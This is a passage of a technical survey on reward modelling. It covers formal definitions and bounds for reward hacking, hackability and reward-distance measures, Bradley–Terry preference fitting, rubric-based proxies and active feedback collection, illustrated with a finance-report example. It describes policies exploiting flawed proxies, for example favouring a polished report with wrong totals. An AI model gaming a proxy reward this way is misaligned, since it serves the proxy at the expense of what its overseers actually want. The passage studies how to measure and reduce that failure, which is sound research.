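Here σ_û and σ_U are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The first condition excludes functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as −U*. The second sets how bad the result must be to count as reward hacking.

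With this threshold, whether a choice counts as reward hacking depends heavily on the reference policy. If the reference policy produces the four reports equally often, its average true utility is 0.525. Optimising P2 gives B, which has a true utility of 0.6, so this isn't reward hacking, despite the regret of 0.3. If the reference policy is instead a competent accountant who produces A 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, P2's correlation with U* is still 0.90. But the reference policy's average true utility is now 0.75, so the same choice of B counts as reward hacking.

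Correlation ignores units, and on its own it says nothing about behaviour that the reference policy never shows. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combine it with a measure of how far the new policy has moved. Write J for a policy's average true reward and Ĵ for its average proxy reward. They prove that

(J(π) − J(π_ref))/σ_U ≥ (1/r) · [ (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_ref))/σ_û − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over outputs sampled from the new policy π, where π_ref is the reference policy. If π always produces the same output, and that output has probability p under π_ref, then χ² is 1/p − 1.

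The bound follows from writing the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). The remainder's average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), so any further rise in the proxy's average must come from the true reward.

For P2 and the reference policy that produces all four reports equally often, always submitting B raises the proxy by 0.93 standard deviations. The χ² divergence is 3, so the term to subtract is 0.75. The bound guarantees an average true utility of at least 0.58, and the actual value is 0.6. With the accountant as reference, B is rarer, so the divergence is 9 and the bound does not guarantee any improvement. For outputs that are very rare under the reference policy, the bound is useless. If the new policy always produces an output that the reference policy produced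 once in a million times, and the correlation is 0.9, the term to subtract is more than 400 standard deviations.

In all five test environments, optimising the proxy without restraint led to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved. The table gives the true reward in three of them. For the chatbot, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy with χ² penalty |
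|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalty compares which states and actions the two policies reach. Comparing only their action probabilities in each state, as chatbot training does, gave no improvement on the reference policy for insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action probabilities, but over many steps it takes patients far outside the healthy range. The last column shows results for the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing the best requires knowing the true reward. The theory suggests a strength, but it depends on r, which a designer also cannot observe. This approach is most useful to someone who already has an acceptable policy and wants to improve on it safely.

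### Hackability

Regret concerns the end of optimisation, but training may stop anywhere along the way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore ask whether any improvement in the proxy could make the true result worse. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

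Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A tie under one function does no harm, only a strict reversal does.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while truly being worth less. A proxy that also leaves out the bedroom is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be either unhackable or hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen.

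Their main theorem applies to larger sets of policies. In any finite environment, if the set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set the same way. A set contains an open set if, roughly, it includes some policy and every sufficiently small adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. The set of all policies that may act at random meets this condition.

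Summaries of this result often drop a condition. In the original paper's abstract, Skalse and colleagues write that two reward functions can only be unhackable "if one of them is constant", omitting equivalent ones. Laidlaw and colleagues write that an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling. This ignores finite sets of policies and other changes to a reward that preserve the ranking. Wang and colleagues describe the definition as covering cases where optimising the proxy lowers true performance, but it requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, whether or not training ever moves from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

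P1 is an example of what the theorem rules out. It never ranks two of the four reports in the opposite order to U*, so it is unhackable for an agent that picks one report. But it is hackable if the agent can choose at random. Submitting A 45 per cent of the time and C 55 per cent has a higher expected value than submitting B for certain under U* (0.68 against 0.6), but a lower one under P1 (0.29 against 0.3). To avoid every such reversal, a proxy for the four reports has to be constant or a positive affine transformation of U*, which is the condition that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem puts on utilities for lotteries.

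The general proof uses the same geometry. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits counting for less. In the space of these visit counts, the value under each reward function increases steadily in one direction. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and in an open set the step can always be made small enough to stay inside the set.

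Skalse and colleagues prove that considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not solve the problem either, because the set of policies within any positive distance of the best still contains an open set. But the reversals can then be tiny. If the agent submits A 99 per cent of the time and uses the two options above for the remaining 1 per cent, P1 still ranks them the wrong way round, but the loss is 0.0008. A definition that counts this as a failure is very strict. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely they are to arise during training.

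For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it. They construct this partner by gradually changing the function until two policies tie, and stopping before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order or make them all equal, so it cannot make two tie without making them all tie. The paper also extends the idea to agents that have the right reward but a wrong model of how the world responds. These agents can also rank two policies backwards, and even a finite set of policies offers no general guarantee for them.

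An unhackable proxy can still lead to a poor choice. For example, a proxy that scores A, B and C at 0.5 each and D at 0.1 never reverses the true order of any pair, but an agent that breaks the tie by submitting C loses 0.4 in true utility. Unhackability is useful when nobody can predict which policies training will pass through, but few proxies will have it.

### Distances that ignore harmless changes

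When an agent earns rewards over many steps, two reward functions can look quite different and still rank policies identically. Multiplying every reward by 3 preserves the ranking, and so does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For example, with no discounting, the agent could receive a bonus of 0.2 on completing a draft and lose it again on submission. Every run that ends in a submission would have the same total reward as before, but the squared error between the two reward functions would not be zero.

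Gleave and colleagues built a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Raising Φ(s) lowers the shaped reward for leaving s, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. For a single choice among the four reports, equally weighted, only the correlation matters. P1 is at a distance of 0.11 from U* and P2 at 0.22.

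EPIC puts an upper limit on regret:

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K measures how well the chosen distribution covers what the two optimal policies do. The limit goes to zero as D does, but it can be very loose. For P2 it comes out above 8, when the most anyone could lose by choosing the wrong report is 0.8.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that ‖R‖ is the wrong measure, because it can be large even when the best and worst achievable policies hardly differ. They also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment. Their own distances use the fact that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and moving reward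 between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, rewards of 2 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 1.

A STARC distance removes shaping and this redistribution, divides each function by its size, and measures the distance between the results. It is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies identically. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

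J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U. With a smaller constant, some pair of policies loses at least that much, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the achievable range. Geometrically, a STARC distance behaves like the angle between two directions of improvement. For the four reports the angle to U* is about 12 degrees for P1 and 26 degrees for P2.

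The STARC experiments compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78, and the comparable STARC distance reached 0.86. Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate for a function that differed from the true one only by shaping was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. The estimates put four alternative reward functions in the expected order, so they may be good enough to compare candidates but not to certify one. These distances are useful for comparing learned rewards before training a policy on any of them, but they require a reference function, and outside benchmarks that has to be a stand-in for the true reward.

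### Which outputs count

Each of these measures depends on a set or distribution of outputs. P2 is the same in every row below, and only the reports under consideration change.

| Reports produced | Mean squared error of P2 | Correlation with U* | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally often | 0.016 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| A and B equally often | 0.031 | −1 | 0.3 |
| C and D equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 |
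| A and B 1% each, C and D 49% each | 0.0006 | 0.99 | 0.3 |

Someone who tested P2 only on C and D would find it perfect. In the last row, P2's error is tiny and its correlation almost perfect, but an agent that drafts enough reports to choose from will still find B and prefer it to A.

The definitions handle this dependence differently. Masters and colleagues do not specify the distribution for their utility gap. Their order criterion covers every output the system might produce, and they warn that changing the sampling settings changes that set. Read literally, the criterion is extremely demanding, because a language model sampled without restriction could produce any text. In practice people check only samples, so the result depends on which samples they use. In the NDCG tests, each manager's rubric ranked eight outputs produced under that rubric, so the scores of 0.80 and 0.87 come from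 different sets of outputs.

Singha averages over the current policy's behaviour, so the measured gap changes during training even if both reward functions stay fixed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compute Kendall's tau on 500 trajectories from policies at various stages of training on the true reward, so the sample may not include the odd behaviour that a flawed reward would encourage.

EPIC needs a distribution that covers whatever the optimal policies might do, but broad coverage has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. STARC distances use the dynamics of a particular environment, so two reward functions at distance zero in one environment may not be at distance zero in another.

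### How the measures are related

The table assumes a single choice from a finite set of outputs, each with a positive probability. It also assumes that the true utility is not constant. "Random policies" are all probability mixtures of the outputs.

| If the proxy has | then it also has | but it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Zero squared error | Every other property in this table | |
| Correlation of exactly 1 | Order equivalence, zero regret, no hackability even with random policies, EPIC and STARC distances of zero | Small squared error; the same behaviour under a KL penalty |
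| Order equivalence | Zero regret; no hackability when the agent picks one output | The same choices under risk or a KL penalty; high correlation; small squared error |
| Zero regret | The best output in this set, if the agent can produce it reliably | The right order below the top; the best choice from a smaller set |
| Small but non-zero squared error | Low regret, if no output is rare | The right order; zero regret |
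| High correlation under a reference policy | A guaranteed gain over that policy, if the proxy gain is large enough for the distance moved | The right order; zero regret |
| No hackability, one output at a time | No strict reversals | Zero regret, because of ties |
| No hackability with random policies, and not constant | Correlation of exactly 1 | Small squared error |
| Small STARC distance | Small worst-case loss relative to the achievable range | The right order; small squared error |

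## Collecting feedback and fitting a proxy

The director cannot write U* down, but can react to reports by scoring them, choosing between them, correcting them or explaining what matters. Inferring utilities from these reactions requires an assumption about how the two are linked, just as reading temperature from the height of mercury requires knowing how mercury expands. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes feedback as a partial observation of a latent utility function and treats fitting a proxy as a statistical problem.

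### From choices to utility differences

In the most common form of feedback, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. The standard link between that choice and U* is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. To derive it, suppose that the director perceives the worth of report i as βU*(i) + εᵢ. Here εᵢ is a random error, drawn afresh for each comparison, and β is larger for a more careful judge. The director picks i over j if

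εⱼ − εᵢ < β(U*(i) − U*(j)).

Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a long right tail. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, so

P(i over j) = σ(β(U*(i) − U*(j))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula as a special case of a more general probabilistic model. To get from an observed share of choices, p, back to utilities, we solve for the difference:

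β(U*(i) − U*(j)) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose 100 finance directors with identical preferences compare A with B, and 80 choose A. The estimated advantage of A over B is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, in units that depend on how noisy the choices are. The true utilities of A and B differ by 0.3, so β is about 4.6. The model predicts that 98 per cent of these directors would choose A over D, and that 61 per cent would choose B over C. With only 100 choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 1.39 runs from about 0.9 to 1.9.

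We can estimate the size of the difference only because the directors' choices were inconsistent. If all 100 had chosen A, the estimate would be infinite, and we would have learned only that A ranks higher. The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the result.

To fit a proxy, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to minimise

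−ln σ(û(chosen) − û(rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons. If 80 per cent of choices favour A over B, this average is lowest when û(A) − û(B) = 1.39, which matches the calculation by hand.

Some annotators are more careful than others, and a model that uses the same β for everyone treats the more consistent ones as having stronger preferences. The same problem arises when averaging users' utilities. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a separate β, or let β vary with the type of question, because the same person may judge accounts well and legal drafting badly.

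Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly, and that an ordinary classifier can do this too. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best draft, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the differences also matters.

The link is harder to choose when people compare parts of a run. Most work assumes that people favour the extract with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores where each extract leads. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has lost no reward so far, yet most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead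 judge an extract by its regret, which in a predictable environment is

V(start) − [rewards during the extract + V(end)],

where V is the best total reward still achievable from a state. In a grid world, this model predicted real people's choices better than the sum of rewards did, and the reward functions fitted with it led to better policies.

The same mistake could affect the financial report. Suppose one extract shows an agent filling in two tables from last year's ledger, and another shows it searching for the current ledger and writing nothing. A director who prefers the second is thinking of the finished report, but a model that only adds up rewards within the extract would conclude that searching for ledgers is valuable in itself. The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people recognise good decisions, and they are less likely to do so outside their own field.

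### Other kinds of feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the same idea to other feedback by treating each response as a choice from a set. In a comparison, the set contains two options. In a demonstration, it contains everything the person could have done, and in a correction, every adjustment they could have made. The probability of a response is proportional to exp(β × its reward). *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) gives separate formulas for ratings and for stops, in which a supervisor halts the agent. The table combines these formulas with the ones Masters and colleagues use.

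| Feedback | Assumed link to U* | Loss | Demand on the stakeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Average score equals U* | Squared error | Keeping a steady scale in mind |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Each rating covers a band of perceived utility | −ln P(rating) | Keeping steady bands in mind |
| Choice between two | σ(β × difference in U*) | −ln P(choice) | Studying two outputs |
| Best of a list, or a ranking | P proportional to exp(βU*) | −ln P(choice), summed for a ranking | Studying every output |
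| Demonstration | P(action) proportional to exp(β × best total reward after it) | −ln P(actions) | Doing the work |
| Stop | More likely as bad decisions build up | −ln P(stopping time) | Watching the agent |
| Written criteria | U* is a weighted sum of the criteria | None, if the stakeholder sets the weights | Knowing in advance what matters |

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error on scores also lowers an upper bound on the expected error in predicting pairwise choices. Because that expected error is an average over pairs, a proxy with a small squared error can still rank a particular pair wrongly, as P2 did when it put B above A.

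Under the formula for lists, adding a copy of one option lowers the share of every other option. With β at 4.6, directors who see all four reports choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 17 per cent. If they also see a second copy of A, the formula keeps the ratio between A and B at four to one and gives the copy the same share as A, so B falls to 10 per cent. But directors who preferred B to one copy of A have no reason to change their minds when they see another. The fixed ratio reflects a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Masters and colleagues cite studies in which people's choices systematically violate it.

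Careful feedback takes a lot of expert time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. Experts needed more than an hour for each comparison of finished work, and agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. If we ignore ties, assume all the pairs are equally close and attribute every disagreement to random error, each expert picks the better output about 82 per cent of the time. But experts might also disagree because they want different things, in which case there is no single U* to estimate. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which explanation is right.

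### When a fitted scorer gets the order right

Masters and colleagues prove a theorem about when fitting recovers the order of U*. Call whatever the director sees an instance, whether it is one report, a pair or a list. For each instance, U* implies a target, such as a probability of 0.8 that the director picks A over B. A scorer g assigns numbers to reports, and a link function turns those numbers into a prediction of the target. The loss compares this prediction with the director's response. The theorem makes three assumptions:

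- Coverage: developers sample the outputs for fitting in the same way as the outputs they will later score.
- Realisability: some setting of the scorer's parameters predicts every target exactly.
- Strict properness: for each instance, the expected loss is lowest at the target and nowhere else.

Log loss illustrates the last assumption. If the true probability is 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.50. Any other prediction has a higher expected loss, such as 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.64 for 0.95. Absolute error is not strictly proper. Its expected value for a prediction t is 0.8(1 − t) + 0.2t, which is lowest at t = 1, so a scorer fitted with it would predict that directors always choose A.

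The proof then averages over instances. On each one, the scorer's expected loss is at least as high as the lowest possible loss, and equals it only if the prediction matches the target. The average excess is therefore zero only if the scorer matches the target on every instance, except perhaps on a set that has probability zero. Realisability guarantees that some setting achieves this. Any setting that minimises the average loss must then achieve it too. For pairs, this means that

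σ(g(i) − g(j)) = σ(β(U*(i) − U*(j))).

Since σ is strictly increasing, g(i) − g(j) must equal β(U*(i) − U*(j)), so g preserves both the order and the relative spacing of the reports under U*. This is more than Masters and colleagues set out to prove, but it requires a stronger assumption than they state, because the target depends on the size of differences in utility and they describe U* as only a ranking.

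Coverage fails when developers change how they generate outputs, for example by drawing more candidates or changing the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are. If no annotator saw a report based on an old ledger, the loss doesn't constrain the score of D. Comparisons also have to connect the outputs. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, the data don't show how A compares with C.

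Realisability fails when the scorer is too simple. Suppose the director values polish in a correct report but thinks it worthless in a report with wrong totals. A weighted sum of "correct" and "polished" cannot represent this, because it adds the same amount for polish in both cases. A large neural network can represent it but needs many labels to learn it, and the theorem assumes unlimited data.

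The properness assumption is the least obvious of the three. Log loss is always strictly proper for predicting what the director will choose, but the theorem also needs those choices to follow from U* by the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose busy directors spend five minutes on each pair and choose the handsome report D over A 60 per cent of the time. The scorer that minimises the loss will rank D above A and match how often directors choose each report, so the loss won't reveal the problem and more labels of the same kind won't fix it.

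### Rubrics as proxies

A rubric uses written criteria instead of a fitted reward model. In Masters and colleagues' notation,

û(y|x) = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + … + wₘνₘ,

where each weight w is positive or zero, the weights add up to 1, and ν is a verifier's score from 0 to 1 for how well the output meets a criterion. The director can read this proxy and change a weight, which is not practical with the parameters of a neural network.

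Many rubrics list criteria without weights. In an example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), one travel plan meets two criteria and another meets two different ones. If the first two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the first plan wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, and the rubric is compatible with both weightings.

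Pan and colleagues tested whether language models recognise this. They gave six open-weight models the exact result on each criterion and told them to declare a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The instructions prohibited majority voting. With reasoning switched off, the models handled every clear case correctly but declared a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same response in both orders of presentation, that response had won on more criteria. A model that did the same here would choose report D, which beats A on file format, tone and formatting and loses only on revenue totals.

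Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. But a model can't learn which trade-off the director wants by reasoning better. Weighting all criteria equally doesn't solve this either. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

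It also matters who scores the criteria. Pan and colleagues used a dataset in which people rated responses on several criteria and then gave an overall preference. Their rule contradicted a person's overall preference 0.6 per cent of the time when applied to that person's own criterion scores, and 28.8 per cent of the time when applied to the average of other people's scores. Two directors can therefore agree on a rubric and still disagree about which report it favours, because they differ on what counts as a professional tone.

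Developers would like language models to write the rubrics, since experts' time is expensive. *RubricBench* (2026) found that using its own rubrics raised one model's accuracy in judging pairs of responses from 38.8 to 57.8 per cent, but that human-written rubrics added about 26 points more. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that, on a different benchmark, self-written rubrics lowered the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B from 57 to 51 per cent. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the problem is that models describe a good answer in general instead of identifying what separates the candidates. Its method, which targets those differences, scored 82.8 on RubricBench, compared with 83.1 with human rubrics. The gap therefore seems to come from how models choose criteria rather than how they apply them.

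### ARCANE: training a manager to write rubrics

In ARCANE, Masters and colleagues train the manager to write a new rubric for each task. The manager reads the task, asks the stakeholder some questions and writes about 12 weighted criteria. The workers receive the rubric as part of their instructions, and the manager can later use it to choose between their drafts.

The manager is trained in two stages. The first is supervised learning, in which it learns to imitate sample dialogues that end in a suitable rubric. A large language model writes the stakeholder's side of these dialogues. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The manager proposes several rubrics for a task, a worker produces an output under each, and the outputs are scored against the task's gold rubric. Training then makes the manager more likely to write the kind of rubric that led to above-average outputs.

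The penalty for questioning the stakeholder is ln(1 + 0.1e + 0.5m + h)/ln 16, where e, m and h are the numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. Ten easy questions give a penalty of 0.25, the same as one hard question. A language model plays the stakeholder and classifies the questions, so the formula is an assumption about the burden on real people.

The experiment used 219 tasks from GDPval, with 175 for training and 44 held out for testing. The manager was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the worker was the much stronger GPT-5. The table shows average scores under the gold rubrics on the held-out tasks.

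| Rubric used by manager and worker | One draft | Best of eight drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| From the manager after supervised training | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| From the manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The gold rubric itself | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With eight drafts, the learned rubrics closed about 70 per cent of the gap between no rubric and the gold rubric. Most of this improvement came from choosing between drafts. When used as instructions for a single draft, the learned rubric added only 0.04, while the gold rubric added 0.12. When the manager chose among eight drafts without a rubric, the result was no better than taking one draft. Reinforcement learning outperformed supervised training by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.018), but it did better on 22 tasks and worse on 19.

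Supervised training raised the manager's NDCG, which measures agreement with the gold ranking, only from 0.80 to 0.81, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.87. The gains were largest in legal work and in content and communication, at around 12 per cent each. Results on data analysis hardly changed, and results on operational tasks got 8 per cent worse. Masters and colleagues suggest that the training helps most where quality is subjective and has many parts. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the dialogue, because the untrained manager was also the only one that asked no questions.

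Both tests use scores from the gold rubrics as a stand-in for U*. Language models judge 74 per cent of the rubrics' criteria and code checks the rest, so the experiment measures how well one proxy agrees with another. The gold rubric's score of 0.81 is an upper limit only because the same rubric guides the work, selects the draft and marks it. If a gold rubric overvalued file formats, a manager that learned to overvalue them too would score higher.

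There is some evidence that the gold rubrics are consistent. When two experts wrote rubrics for the same 20 tasks, their weights differed by an average of 3.2 points. This doesn't show that either rubric ranks outputs as a client would. Patwardhan and colleagues, who created the tasks, recommend grading them by blind comparison by human experts, which would be a more independent test of ARCANE. The choice of judges is also a concern, because Masters and colleagues say they chose judges from different model families than the workers to avoid favouritism, but they list a GPT-4.1 judge for GPT-5 workers.

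The calibration theorem does not fill this gap, because it applies to a scorer fitted with a strictly proper loss, whereas the manager learns by imitating text and then by reinforcement. Masters and colleagues make this distinction. Only the experiment provides evidence that the manager's rubrics are faithful, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a gold rubric is correct.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

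A director might write one sample report, compare ten pairs and halt the agent twice. Developers often fit a separate reward model to each kind of feedback and average them, or add up the losses with weights chosen by hand. Baur and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | all feedback) ∝ P(reward function) × P(comparisons | reward function) × P(demonstrations | reward function) × …

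The formula for each kind of feedback then determines how much that feedback counts. Computing this exactly is too slow for most problems, so their system, MAVRL, trains a neural network to approximate it. The table shows how well policies trained on the inferred rewards performed in three of the six environments. A random policy scores 0, and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100.

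| Environment | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Ratings only | All three plus stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 95.3 |
| Lunar lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 93.5 |

The combination had more data in total than any single feedback type. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of data equal, combinations still matched or beat the best single type in the continuous-control tasks. In the grid worlds, collecting all the data from one informative type often worked better.

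They also tested what happens when the assumed noise is wrong. With all four types of feedback, corrupting the comparisons, ratings or stops left at least 90 per cent of the original performance in two grid worlds, but corrupting the demonstrations left only 38 to 50 per cent. All the feedback was simulated. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that errors in different kinds of feedback are independent, which may not be true of real people. A director who skims reports could overrate D and also choose it over A, and the formula would count this as two independent pieces of evidence.

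### Choosing what to ask

In the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons between options of similar utility provide the most information about the utility difference. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the two options. With the director's β of 4.6, this is 0.24 for B against C but only 0.02 for A against D, because almost everyone would choose A. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore concentrates on near-ties. The trade-off is that near-ties are hard to judge, and confusing B with C loses only 0.1 in true utility.

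Developers have to select questions using estimated probabilities, which can help expose errors in a rubric. The faulty rubric scored A at 0.75 and D at 0.80, so a system looking for near-ties might well ask the director to compare them. One answer would show that the weights were wrong. If the rubric had put D far ahead, the system would not have asked.

Choosing comparisons adaptively can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind track the reward model's uncertainty, use it to choose comparisons, and update both the reward model and the language model as answers arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched standard training on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold reduction at a million labels. Many teams can't adapt their questions this way because they send comparisons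 to annotators in batches. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives a method for choosing the whole batch in advance under a fixed budget.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use earlier feedback to find out what a person forgot to teach. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to its distance from people. The system keeps what it learned about keeping the cup upright, discards its unreliable estimate for distance, and asks about pairs of movements that differ in distance. In simulation, this improved the reward after five questions by an average of 13 per cent over a standard method for selecting questions.

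In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues also told participants which feature to focus on. This improved the learned reward and reduced the participants' workload. But in simulations where the earlier teaching had missed only one feature, these explanations helped at first and then made the results worse. The answers no longer contained information about how to balance that feature against the others. In the study with people, the researchers also gave the system the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to infer.

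Comparisons are not always much easier than demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, people rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, against 31.7 for guiding a robot arm by hand in an earlier study. With physical demand excluded, the workloads were similar, at 20.1 for answering questions and 22.7 for guiding the arm. A financial report involves no such physical work, so the effort saved by using comparisons would depend on how long the director needs to study each pair.

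### Asking before any outputs exist

All of these comparisons require outputs, which can be slow or dangerous to produce. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose reward functions for pandemic rules, insulin and traffic were discussed earlier, avoid this problem with a method called EARS. One language model plays the stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and together they design a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. EARS then generates outcomes by choosing random values for these features, collects preferences between pairs of outcomes, and fits a weight for each feature. Paired outcomes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to judge.

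Before any worker started writing, this approach could have the director compare a plain report with correct totals to a polished one with last year's totals. This comparison would directly test the trade-off that the sample rubric got wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared EARS with asking a language model to write a reward function from a description of the goals. Both methods received the same realistic description, which a language model used in EARS to label the pairs. Compared with the directly written reward function, EARS raised the rank correlation with the true reward from 0.27 to 0.85 for one insulin objective but lowered it from 0.27 to about zero for one traffic objective. When the model wrote the reward function directly, a very detailed description was often no better than no description, which suggests that prose is a poor way to communicate exact trade-offs.

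In a separate test, labels based on the true reward also gave good results, and EARS needed no more of them than methods that compared real trajectories. The true reward could not score imagined outcomes, so the researchers labelled them with a substitute fitted to the same 500 trajectories they later used to grade the results, which made the test somewhat favourable to EARS. No humans labelled pairs in either test. Some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such outcomes meaningfully.

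## What feedback cannot reveal about the true utility

When 80 out of 100 directors chose report A over report B, the estimated advantage of A was 1.39, give or take about 0.5. If 8,000 out of 10,000 directors chose A, the margin of error would fall to about 0.05. Enough data can make this kind of error arbitrarily small. But if the directors only skimmed the reports, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

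A utility function is identifiable from some kind of feedback if unlimited feedback of that kind would determine it. Several things can prevent this or make the estimate wrong. More than one utility function may fit the data. The assumed link between people's utilities and their choices may be wrong. The stakeholder may see only part of what the agent did, or the data may mix answers from people who want different things.

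### Several utilities that fit the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. The data are unlimited, so f gives exact choice probabilities and not just a sample of choices. If the true reward function is R*, a learner can end up with any R for which f(R) = f(R*). Let g be whatever we want to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

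f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, all the reward functions that fit the data must lead to the same decision. The table lists, for each data source, the changes to a reward function that would not affect the data. It assumes that people behave exactly as the model describes and that β is known. It omits rewards for events that can never happen, which rarely matter.

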